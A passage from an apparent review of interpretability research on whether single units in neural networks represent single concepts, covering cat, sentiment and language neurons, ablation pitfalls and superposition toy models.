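Wu and colleagues found this when they searched this way. They then fitted each neuron's response with a curve of the form *b*₀ + *b*₁*n* + *b*₂*n*², which can peak in the middle, and tested the fit on held-out numbers. Bell-shaped neurons now appeared in every model. They made up as many as 43% of the top 30 number neurons in one Llama model, but few or none of the top 30 in the Qwen models. The new criterion can also miss selective neurons, because a curve of this form has only one peak. It would poorly fit a neuron that responds to even numbers or to both 7 and 30.

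In another test, Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English. They ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each affects the model's predictions in a language, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off "Chinese" neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but switching off "English" neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they instead ranked neurons by how much more active they were in one language than in the other, the effect was significant in seven of nine models for each language. Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but by these counts the apparent difference between the languages disappears. Under either ranking, most models had some neurons that mattered more for one language.

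Selection also inflated the scores of individual neurons. A standard measure of separation, d′, is the difference between a neuron's average activations with and without a concept, divided by their typical spread. In one representative model, the most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to choose them, but only about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the d′ on new data was lower than the d′ the same search found for made-up concepts.

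The other two tests used whole activation vectors. Adding a concept's direction to the residual stream seemed to affect larger models more, but this trend disappeared once Wu and colleagues scaled the addition to the size of the stream and chose the layer using separate concepts. A probe for the latitude and longitude of cities worked in all 17 models, and was the only one of the four tests that did not involve choosing neurons or changing activations.

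### What a sound claim needs

The first requirement is to choose units on one set of data and measure their selectivity on another, especially when there are few data and many units. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) ranked the MLP neurons of several language models by average precision to find neurons for five personality traits, using the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, 12 for each trait. A neuron that ranked the statements at random would have about a 1 in 6,900 chance of putting statements about a given trait in all of the top five places. Among 450,000 such neurons, roughly the number in Llama 3 8B, about 65 would do so by chance. The paper selected the top 1,000 neurons for each trait using all 60 statements, so the scores alone cannot show how many of those neurons are really selective. Statements from a different questionnaire would be a better test,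 and would also show whether the neurons respond to the trait or to one questionnaire's wording.

A claim of selectivity should also list the alternatives that the researchers tested. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, measure how much a unit's activation reveals about each concept on a list, then define its selectivity for one concept as

information about that concept ÷ total information about all listed concepts

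Suppose a unit's information score is 0.2 for heart disease and 0.02 for every other diagnosis. Its selectivity for heart disease is 0.30 if the list has 24 diagnoses, but only 0.03 if the list has 354. Knauer and colleagues used lists of both lengths to study a network that makes predictions from hospital records, and warn that the scores depend on the length of the list. A list can also be too short to include other things the unit responds to, as the sampling argument about concept cells showed.

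Researchers also need to know what score they would get without any real selectivity. Knauer and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the patients' diagnoses and each time recorded the best score among all pairs of units and diagnoses. Less than 1% of the units had scores too high to be easily explained by chance. Random units from the same network are another useful baseline. Huang and colleagues trained probes on 16 neurons with similar descriptions to detect the concept described. These probes got an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for probes on 16 random neurons, so the descriptions did little to locate the concept. Researchers making claims about single units also need to compare them with random directions, which looked as meaningful as individual neurons in BERT.

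An untrained network is a stricter baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used an auxiliary network to extract directions from language models, then scored machine-written descriptions of those directions. In many settings, the scores were about as high for models with random weights as for trained ones. A random model can respond consistently to particular words without having learned anything about them, so a high score is not evidence of a learned concept.

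Finally, researchers should examine inputs from the whole range of a unit's activations, including zero. Most of the monarchs and nearly all the false alarms were below the butterfly unit's highest activations. A unit can still be dedicated to one thing if it responds weakly to others, as in the reading model that partly activates its BLUE unit when given BLUR. *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017) describes another reading model with one unit for each of about 30,000 words, in which a typical unit responds to about 50 words.

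## Units found for single concepts in trained networks, and what they do

The designers of the reading model that Bowers describes gave each word its own unit. Nobody assigns concepts to the hidden units of a trained network, yet researchers have repeatedly found individual units that seem to represent a single thing, such as cats, aeroplanes or the sentiment of a review. Later work has mostly confirmed that these units respond roughly as described, but the evidence is mixed on whether the network depends on them.

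### Cats and aeroplanes in image networks

The "cat neuron" became the best-known early example. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether something like a grandmother cell could form in a network trained on unlabeled images. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct the frames. They then tested every neuron as a cat detector on 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, using the best of 20 thresholds for each neuron.

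The best neuron for detecting cats was right about 75% of the time. Answering "no cat" to every picture would have scored 64.8%, so the neuron avoided a little over a quarter of those errors. Before training, the best neuron in the same network scored 66%. A face neuron scored 81.7% and kept responding when faces changed size or turned to the side. When Le and colleagues removed images with faces from the training set, the best face neuron scored only 72.5%, so the original must have learned from faces. These experiments measured how the neurons respond but not how the rest of the network uses them.

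Le and colleagues looked for particular concepts, but in *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues took each unit and looked for the concept that fitted it best. In the image networks they studied, a unit applies the same weights at every position in a picture, which produces a map of activations. They marked the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with areas that people had labelled with 1,197 concepts. The unit got the label with the highest IoU, provided that IoU was above 0.04.

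An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low, since two areas of the same size can meet it by sharing just under 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. In the last convolutional layer of one network, however, human raters found a clear meaning in 194 of 256 units. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of these, compared with 91% for labels written by other people.

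Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes of this layer at random. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though the network could be adjusted to undo the rotation and classify every picture as before. This is good evidence that the units' own axes are special in this image network, whereas random directions in BERT's output vector had looked as meaningful as single neurons.

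In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They found a unit that responds to aeroplanes, with an IoU of 0.09, even though the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar". On a different collection of photographs, a threshold on this unit had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and its accuracy on everything else. As with the butterfly unit, a detector with this score can still give many false alarms when aeroplanes are rare.

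### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) reports a unit for a more abstract concept, the sentiment of a review. The OpenAI researchers trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the units' final activations, with an L1 penalty to keep the number of units small. One unit had a much larger weight than the rest. A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

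Radford and colleagues inferred that almost all of the model's information about sentiment was in this one unit. But their comparison shows only that the other units add little once the sentiment unit is available, which would also be true if the other units carried the same information. To find out what the other units contain, one has to test them without the sentiment unit.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this on four sets of reviews, training a new classifier each time:

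| Units available to the classifier | Film sentences (SST) | Short film reviews (MR) | Product reviews (CR) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. On the film sentences, classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the one that used only the sentiment unit. It is remarkable that one unit does nearly as well as 100 others together, but the information is also spread over the rest of the layer. Donnelly and Roegiest trained the language model again and found another strongly predictive unit, which had high activations for negative reviews instead of positive ones.

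They removed the unit from the classifier, not from the language model, so their result concerns where the information is, not what the model uses when it writes. Radford and colleagues provided better evidence of the latter by fixing the unit's value while the model generated text. The model wrote positive reviews when the value was set to one extreme, and negative reviews with some positive sentences when it was set to the other. A single unit can therefore strongly influence what a network does even if many others carry the same information. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* finds that, in more recent language models, a single direction captures most of the sentiment across a range of tasks.

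### Units that recognise words and pictures, and units that recur

The units described so far each dealt with one kind of input. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match pictures with captions, and some of its units respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written text. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, describes these "multimodal neurons" as a striking counterpart to the Jennifer Aniston cell. The most famous one responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. In the sleep study, only 27% of the apparently selective human cells showed this kind of invariance. However, spiders and Spider-Man are two different but associated things, like Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren.

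Researchers began to search language models for many concepts at once. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used sparse probes, which detect a concept using only a small number of neurons, and found clear examples of both monosemantic neurons and superposition.

A year later Wes Gurnee and colleagues asked whether the same neurons appear each time a model is trained. They took five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights and correlated the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of the neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in another model. Gurnee and colleagues called these neurons universal and found that most had a clear interpretation. Someone who labels a neuron outside this group has probably learned something about only one training run.

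### A search in hospital records

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (January 2026) looked for these cells in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The study gave TabPFN records from emergency departments, took 192 activations from each of its 12 layers, and compared these 2,304 "neurons" with the patients' diagnoses. A neuron's score for a diagnosis is −ln *q*, where *q* is the fraction of all neurons that carry at least as much information about that diagnosis as it does. As in *ConceptTracer*, a neuron's selectivity for a diagnosis is its score for that diagnosis divided by the sum of its scores for all the listed diagnoses.

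The search picked out one neuron for each of four prediction tasks:

| The model predicts | Best-matching diagnosis | Score | Selectivity | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | No |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | No |

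A perfect grandmother cell would have a selectivity close to 1, and the paper reports finding none. The selected neuron's score of 6.13 weakens the result further, because it corresponds to *q* = 5/2,304, which means that at least four other neurons were as informative about malformations. The selected neuron stood out mainly because it ranked low for other diagnoses. The inputs most informative about its activation were earlier stays in intensive care, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, none of which is specific to malformations. The significance test also assumes that the neurons' scores are independent, which is unlikely within a single network.

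### Neurons for languages

Multilingual models provide a cleaner test, because it is easy to say which language a text is in. Researchers usually look for language-specific neurons by counting how often each neuron's activation is positive in each language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole range of activations. If *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) describe how often a neuron takes the value *v* in two languages, their overlap is

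∫ min(*p*(*v*), *q*(*v*)) d*v*

One method for finding language neurons measures how much a neuron's activation values overlap between two languages. The overlap is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both languages and 0 if it never takes the same value in both. For each neuron, the method splits seven languages into two groups that overlap as little as possible and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. In Llama 3.1 8B, 3,626 of about 459,000 neurons had a clear enough split to count as language neurons, and 2,972 of these were assigned to a single language.

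To test what these neurons do, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average activation in the other languages. The table shows how much this reduced the probability the model gave to the correct next token in Wikipedia articles, calculated from the average fall in log probability.

| Language | Neurons for this language alone | Probability of the correct token divided by |
|---|---|---|
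| English | 188 | 4.3 |
| French | 780 | 3.3 |
| Spanish | 616 | 6.3 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 5.3 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 1.8 |
| Japanese | 247 | 4.9 |
| Chinese | 27 | 1.01 |

The other languages were almost unaffected. Shifting the same number of random neurons by comparable amounts lowered the probability by only about 1%. Six of the seven languages therefore have neurons that are both selective and important, though each language has hundreds of them rather than one.

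Chinese is the exception. Of the roughly 400 neurons associated with Chinese, 93.3% were also associated with at least one other language, and 232 formed a group shared with Japanese, which uses many of the same written characters. Replacing these 232 divided the probability of the correct token by about 3.5 in Chinese and 2.5 in Japanese.

The size of this exception depends on which languages were tested. Without Japanese, the 232 shared neurons would have looked specific to Chinese, raising the proportion of Chinese neurons that seemed language-specific from 7% to about 64%. Similarly, adding Portuguese might show that many of the "Spanish" neurons are shared with Portuguese.

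### Do selective units matter more than others?

The language neurons were found by searching for selective neurons, and they turned out to matter. A well-known earlier study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), had found no connection between a unit's selectivity and its importance. The study used the class-mean measure described earlier to calculate how selective each unit in three image classifiers was for the class that activated it most. It then fixed one unit at a time at zero and recorded how much the network's performance fell.

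In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In a large network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

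Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a unit matters to a particular class. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that only one class depends on can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately. In a network that recognised 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

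More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered the accuracy of some class by over 10 points when removed. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest loss in any single class quite well. This reconciles the two studies for networks with hundreds of classes. It explains less about the ten-class network, where losing one class entirely could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points.

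Removing several units together lowers a network's accuracy on a single class more than removing one. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units of one layer by their importance for recognising ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses.

| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
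| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

They ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so the result isn't an accident of how the units were chosen. The result was also typical. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left accuracy on that class at 53.0% on average.

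The network recognises ski resorts by their parts, not with a single unit, and its snow unit presumably helps it recognise other wintry scenes too. Units that were important for many classes tended to be easier to interpret than units that mattered to only one. The selectivity measure used by Morcos and colleagues would give a snow unit in such a network a low score, because snow appears in several classes. They acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features like snow.

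Removing units from a trained network also can't show whether the network had to develop them, so researchers have to change the training to find out. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos did this by adding a penalty for class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports their finding that networks do not need selective units to perform well and sometimes do better without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does seem important during the first passes through the data. Ordinary training may therefore lead a network to rely on selective units that a different training procedure would have avoided.

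### Knowledge neurons

In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues argued that BERT has something like a few neurons for each fact about the world, a surprising claim because facts are much more numerous than kinds of scene. For a fact such as the capital of Ireland, they gave the model several differently worded sentences with the answer missing, and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the right answer. They kept the neurons that contributed under most wordings and called them knowledge neurons. Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less probable, and amplifying them made it more probable.

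Two years later, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues called the idea an oversimplification at best. They used the same kind of editing to change how models handle certain grammatical patterns, which are not facts. An edit that changes "Dublin" to another word may only show that the neurons affect which word comes next. A neuron that stored a fact should also affect other uses of it, such as naming the country whose capital is Dublin.

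The entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B are a stronger case, because suppressing one affected more than a single answer. But results were weaker in other model families, so language models may not generally store knowledge this way.

### How removal can mislead

Removing a unit can understate its importance if another unit can do the same job. If either of two units is enough for a network to detect snow, a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both would leave the network unable to detect snow. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that this kind of redundancy may explain some of the conflicting results about selective units.

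*TinyEmo* (2024) examined a model that recognises emotions in pictures. It found one neuron for which 49 of the 50 strongest activations came from pictures expressing love, and another for which all 50 came from sad pictures. Switching off individual neurons hardly changed the model's accuracy, which the paper attributes to compensation by other neurons. That may be right, but the accuracy was averaged over all the emotions, so it could hide a loss confined to love or sadness.

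Whole directions can be redundant too. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) removed directions associated with emotions from two language models and tested the models on film reviews. Removing these directions lowered accuracy by only 0.66 and 0.57 percentage points more than removing random directions did, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

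Removing a unit can damage recognition of concepts that the unit does not stand for. Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to signs on a white background, and the network became worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Someone who tested only ambulances would have concluded that the unit stood for ambulances. The neuron behind the super weight in Llama-7B is an extreme case, since removing its main output damages every concept.

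An average across classes can hide gains as well as losses. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network recognised some classes better after a tenth or a quarter of the units in a layer were removed. This can happen if a unit makes the network answer "bedroom" too often. Removing that unit will cause errors on bedrooms but correct some on hotel rooms.

The result also depends on what value replaces the unit's activation. Researchers often use zero to represent the concept's absence. This suits a ReLU unit that responds to something rare, because its activation is usually zero, and it may be why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at zero did less damage than fixing them at their average. Zero is a worse choice for the language neurons in Llama. Depending on the model, between 63% and 72% of the English neurons had a negative average activation on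 English text, and setting one of these to zero might push it towards the value it takes in French. Methods that look only for positive activations also miss these neurons.

### Watching or removing a concept through one unit

One way to detect when a model is processing a concept is to monitor a unit that responds to it. This can work even if other parts of the network carry the same information. The sentiment unit, for example, classified film reviews nearly as accurately as the whole layer, although the network also carried sentiment information elsewhere. But the unit must still track the concept when the inputs change.

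Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every film sentence. The accuracy of a classifier that used the whole layer's final activations, including the sentiment unit, fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding one word to full-length reviews made little difference, but adding ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. Averaging the activations over the whole text largely solved the problem but lowered accuracy on ordinary film sentences by about four points. A monitor that gives wrong answers when one word is added isn't safe to rely on where someone has a reason to manipulate it.

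A probe's reading can also change without a matching change in the model's behaviour. Harada and Hamada set personality-selective neurons in Llama 3 8B to extreme values and checked which of five traits a probe then detected. When they changed 30% of the MLP neurons in one layer, the probe switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, but the trait that the model named in its answer hardly changed. Changing 30% of the neurons throughout the model affected the answer more, but even for the most responsive trait, the answer switched to the intended trait only about half the time, and it often switched to a third trait instead.

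Deleting a concept is harder than detecting it, because deletion requires disabling every unit that can detect the concept without disrupting anything else those units do. Removing 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. The removal must also have damaged recognition of other scenes, though this would not be apparent from the average. A drop of 0.7 points averaged over 365 equally tested classes is a total loss of more than 200 points, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of them.

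In the same study, Bau and colleagues removed 20 "tree" units from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree area disappeared, but some trees remained. Other objects stayed in place, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. In Llama 3.1 8B, none of the neurons the study identified offer a good way to remove Chinese alone. Removing the 27 that serve only Chinese makes almost no difference, and removing the larger group that does affect Chinese also removes much of the model's Japanese.

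Small groups of neurons may still be a practical place to intervene. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Anyone who removes such a group should measure the damage to each related concept, then train a new probe on the remaining units. When the sentiment neuron was removed, a new classifier recovered practically all of the performance.

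## Why training gives some concepts their own unit and mixes the rest

Radford and colleagues studied a network that carried sentiment in one unit and also across the rest of its layer. Training rewarded the network only for predicting the next character correctly, not for giving any concept its own unit. Whether a concept ends up in its own unit depends on how the layer computes, which concepts occur together and, to some extent, chance.

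### Rotating two concepts

Suppose a layer of two units represents a dog as (1, 0) and a bridge as (0, 1), so each unit responds to one concept. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives each unit a nonzero value for both concepts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for the dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations for the bridge | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Distance between them | 1.41 | 1.41 |
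| Weights that read "dog" | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Result for the dog and the bridge | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Both units now respond to both concepts, but the distance between the concepts is the same. A later unit can still pick out the dog perfectly if its weights rotate too. If the layer only passes on weighted sums, training doesn't favor the first arrangement over the second. Only rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees give each concept its own unit, so an arrangement chosen at random will almost certainly mix them.

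Elhage and colleagues give a more general version of this argument for word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. If we multiply the embeddings by any invertible matrix *M* and the weights that follow by its inverse, the two changes cancel. The coordinates change, but the model's output stays the same. Such a layer has no privileged basis, so there is no point in asking what one of its coordinates means.

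*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats polysemantic neurons as a consequence of this freedom to rotate. In its examples from ResNet50, an image classifier, one neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. However, these neurons come after a ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, so the freedom to rotate cannot fully explain why they mix concepts.

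### What a nonlinearity changes

The two arrangements are no longer equivalent if a ReLU follows the two units. The original vectors pass through unchanged because they contain no negative numbers, but the rotated vector for "bridge", (−0.71, 0.71), becomes (0, 0.71). The weights that detect "dog" in the rotated arrangement now give 0.5 for a bridge instead of 0, and the distance between the rotated vectors falls from 1.41 to 0.71.

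The same thing happens in larger layers. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the dot product of two activation vectors is zero only if the product at every unit is zero. Two concepts with perpendicular activation vectors therefore cannot share an active unit, though each may use several units.

Elhage and colleagues call the units' axes a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as a ReLU, makes them special. A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with units but does not guarantee it. This effect also disappears if the ReLU doesn't change any of its inputs. For example, adding a bias of 1 to both units turns the rotated bridge into (0.29, 1.71), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the concepts can again rotate a little without any loss.

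*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses the ReLU to predict which units will be easiest to interpret. If only one of two units has a positive total, only that unit is active after the ReLU, so it has to represent the input by itself. Units that are often active while others are silent should therefore be easier to interpret, and the paper reports a significant correlation of this kind in an image network.

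### Units compared with random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether single units are more meaningful than random directions in the same layer. They compared the images that most activated a unit with the images that scored highest along a random direction, using AlexNet and a network that read handwritten digits. One AlexNet unit responded to white flowers, and one random direction picked out dogs with brown heads. They concluded that the random directions were as meaningful as the units, and that the information is in the layer's activation space as a whole.

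This test was weak because Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and displayed four units and four random directions for each network. Top examples can also suggest a meaning for almost any direction, as the study of BERT later found. Bau and colleagues' rotation test provides better evidence because it used a fixed list of labelled concepts, and its results favoured the units' own axes.

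Even if units are better than random directions, other directions may be better still. Klindt and colleagues grouped images by their activations in an early layer of a ResNet50, using K-means clustering, and treated the centre of each group as a direction. For each direction and each unit, they measured how similar the five highest-scoring images were to one another. This similarity was higher on average for the 256 directions than for the layer's 256 units. The same method gave similar results for recordings from monkey visual cortex.

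The comparison somewhat favours K-means, because K-means groups images with similar activations and the score is higher for similar images. The advantage over single units was also present in an untrained network, so training did not create it. But training did change the best predictor of which images would activate a unit or direction, from colour to the kind of object.

Klindt and colleagues also added the activations of pairs of units. Most sums were harder to interpret than the more interpretable unit of the pair, but a good fraction were easier. Pairing helped least for units that were already easy to interpret. One would expect this if the layer had single-concept units for some concepts and represented other concepts across several units.

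### When sharing a dimension pays

A ReLU makes it costly for concepts to share units, so why do they share so often? One answer is that a layer has too few units, and Elhage and colleagues built small "toy" networks to study how training deals with the shortage. The input is a list of *n* features, which stand for concepts. Each feature is absent (zero) most of the time and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list *x* into a smaller number of hidden activations, *h*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

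*h* = *Wx*, then *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the weight matrix *W* is the direction for one feature. Training minimises the loss, which is the squared error of each feature multiplied by its importance *I*ᵢ and added up:

loss = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Importance stands for how useful the feature would be to the rest of a real network. After training, a column close to zero means the network does not represent the feature. A column perpendicular to all the others means the feature has a dimension to itself. Otherwise, the feature is in superposition.

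The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden unit. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, and the importances are 1 and *I*, where *I* is at most 1. The network can dedicate the unit to the first feature, so that *h* = *x*₁. It then reconstructs that feature exactly, and can do no better for the second than always give its average value, *p*/2. The expected loss is

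*I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4)

Alternatively, the features can share the unit by pushing it in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exact, because the sign of *h* identifies the feature and the ReLU sets the other output to zero. If both are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths. Both are present with probability *p*², and the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 has an average square of 1/6, so the expected loss is

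(1 + *I*)*p*²/6

Sharing is better when *p* is less than 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*).

| Chance that a feature is present | Importance of the second feature | Loss if dedicated | Loss if shared | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | Dedicate the unit |
| 10% | 1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | Share it |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 | Share it |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | Dedicate the unit |

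Training can also adjust the strengths of the weights and the biases, so the exact boundary may differ slightly. But the example shows why both rarity and importance matter. Sharing causes errors only when the features occur together, which is rare if each is rare. If the second feature is unimportant enough, even those few errors raise the loss more than ignoring that feature would.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with 20 features and five hidden dimensions. Without the final ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, first in opposite pairs, as in the example, and then in more complicated arrangements. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition, including the most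 important.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats ignoring, mixing and isolating a feature as giving it none, part or all of a dimension.

The toy network's hidden layer has no ReLU of its own, so when it has two or more units, the architecture does not favor directions that line up with single units. A feature can have its own dimension that lies halfway between the axes of two units. The toy network therefore explains when a concept gets its own dimension, but lining that dimension up with a unit requires a further nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues also thought it very unclear how far the results would carry over to real networks.

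Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained much larger versions with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present at a time on average. When the hidden layer was narrow, the network represented some features and left others out almost completely, although nothing distinguished the two groups. As the layer widened, the network represented more of them until none was left out. It always represented more features than the layer had dimensions, so there was superposition at every width.

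Guo and colleagues calculate that the width needed to represent every feature grows roughly in proportion to

*E* × log(*n*/*E*)

where *E* is the average number of features present. With their figures this is about 265, multiplied by an unknown constant of moderate size. When some features were more common than others, the network represented the common ones first and gave them more space. Common and important concepts are therefore the best candidates for a dimension of their own.

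### Mixing by accident

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues which found that a network's random starting weights can make neurons polysemantic even when there are enough units for every concept. A neuron may happen to start out close to several concepts, and training then strengthens its response to all of them.

Concepts could easily end up sharing a unit by chance. Suppose training assigns each of 100 concepts to whichever of 1,000 units happens to respond to it most strongly at the start. Each of the 4,950 pairs of concepts then has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit, so on average about five pairs will. The chance that no two concepts share a unit is below 1%, even though at least 900 units are left unused. If the network has to distinguish two concepts that share a unit, training can use another unit to tell them apart and leave the first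 responding to both.

The two explanations can be tested on a layer with more units than concepts. If a shortage of units causes all mixing, the layer should have none. If starting weights are responsible, some mixing should remain, and the concepts that share units should differ between training runs. Researchers cannot easily run this test on a real language model because they do not know how many concepts it represents.

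Some apparent mixing may also come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that activate the same neuron may express different concepts but share a word. A neuron that activates for both river banks and savings banks looks polysemantic if researchers count meanings, but it may just respond to the word "bank".

### Holding several things at once

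In the two-feature example, sharing fails when both features are present. A task that often requires a network to represent several things at once should therefore favour dedicated units. When two distributed patterns are active in the same units, they blend, and it may be impossible to work out which patterns produced the blend. Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem in 1986, and psychologists call it the superposition catastrophe. The ghosts that Rosenfeld and Touretzky counted are one form of it.

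Bowers and colleagues tested the idea on networks that had to hold several words in memory and then recall them. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut, who designed the original model, had claimed that it succeeded by keeping several distributed patterns active together. Bowers and colleagues recorded the hidden units one at a time and found many that responded selectively to a particular letter or word. For example, one of 200 hidden units responded to "cot". Networks that had to hold more words learned more of these selective units.

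Bowers also reports that these networks could recall lists of new words only when they had learned local representations. This is surprising because generalising to new items is supposed to be a strength of distributed codes. Local representations probably helped because a unit for each letter can be reused in any word, as in Olah's codes built from parts.

Another old suggestion is that networks are more likely to form dedicated units when they learn arbitrary pairings, such as faces with names, because similar inputs then need unrelated outputs. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, found little support for this. They counted a unit as local if its activation for one item differed from its activation for every other item by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

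They first trained networks to pair random patterns of ones and zeros, varying the number of pairs, the number of hidden units and the proportion of ones in the input. They trained ten networks for each of the 36 combinations. None of the networks had any local units, even when they lowered the threshold to 0.3. The result was the same when ten different inputs shared each output, so that the network had to learn categories.

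Local units did appear when Vankov and Bowers trained networks on 400 photographs of 40 people to give the same output for all photographs of the same person. These networks learned local representations for an average of six people, while networks trained to give a different output for each photograph learned none. Vankov and Bowers had no good explanation for these results. The photographs differed from the random patterns in several ways, including having shades of grey and showing real things, so the experiments do not identify which difference mattered. Most units in every network remained unselective.

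### Restricting the connections

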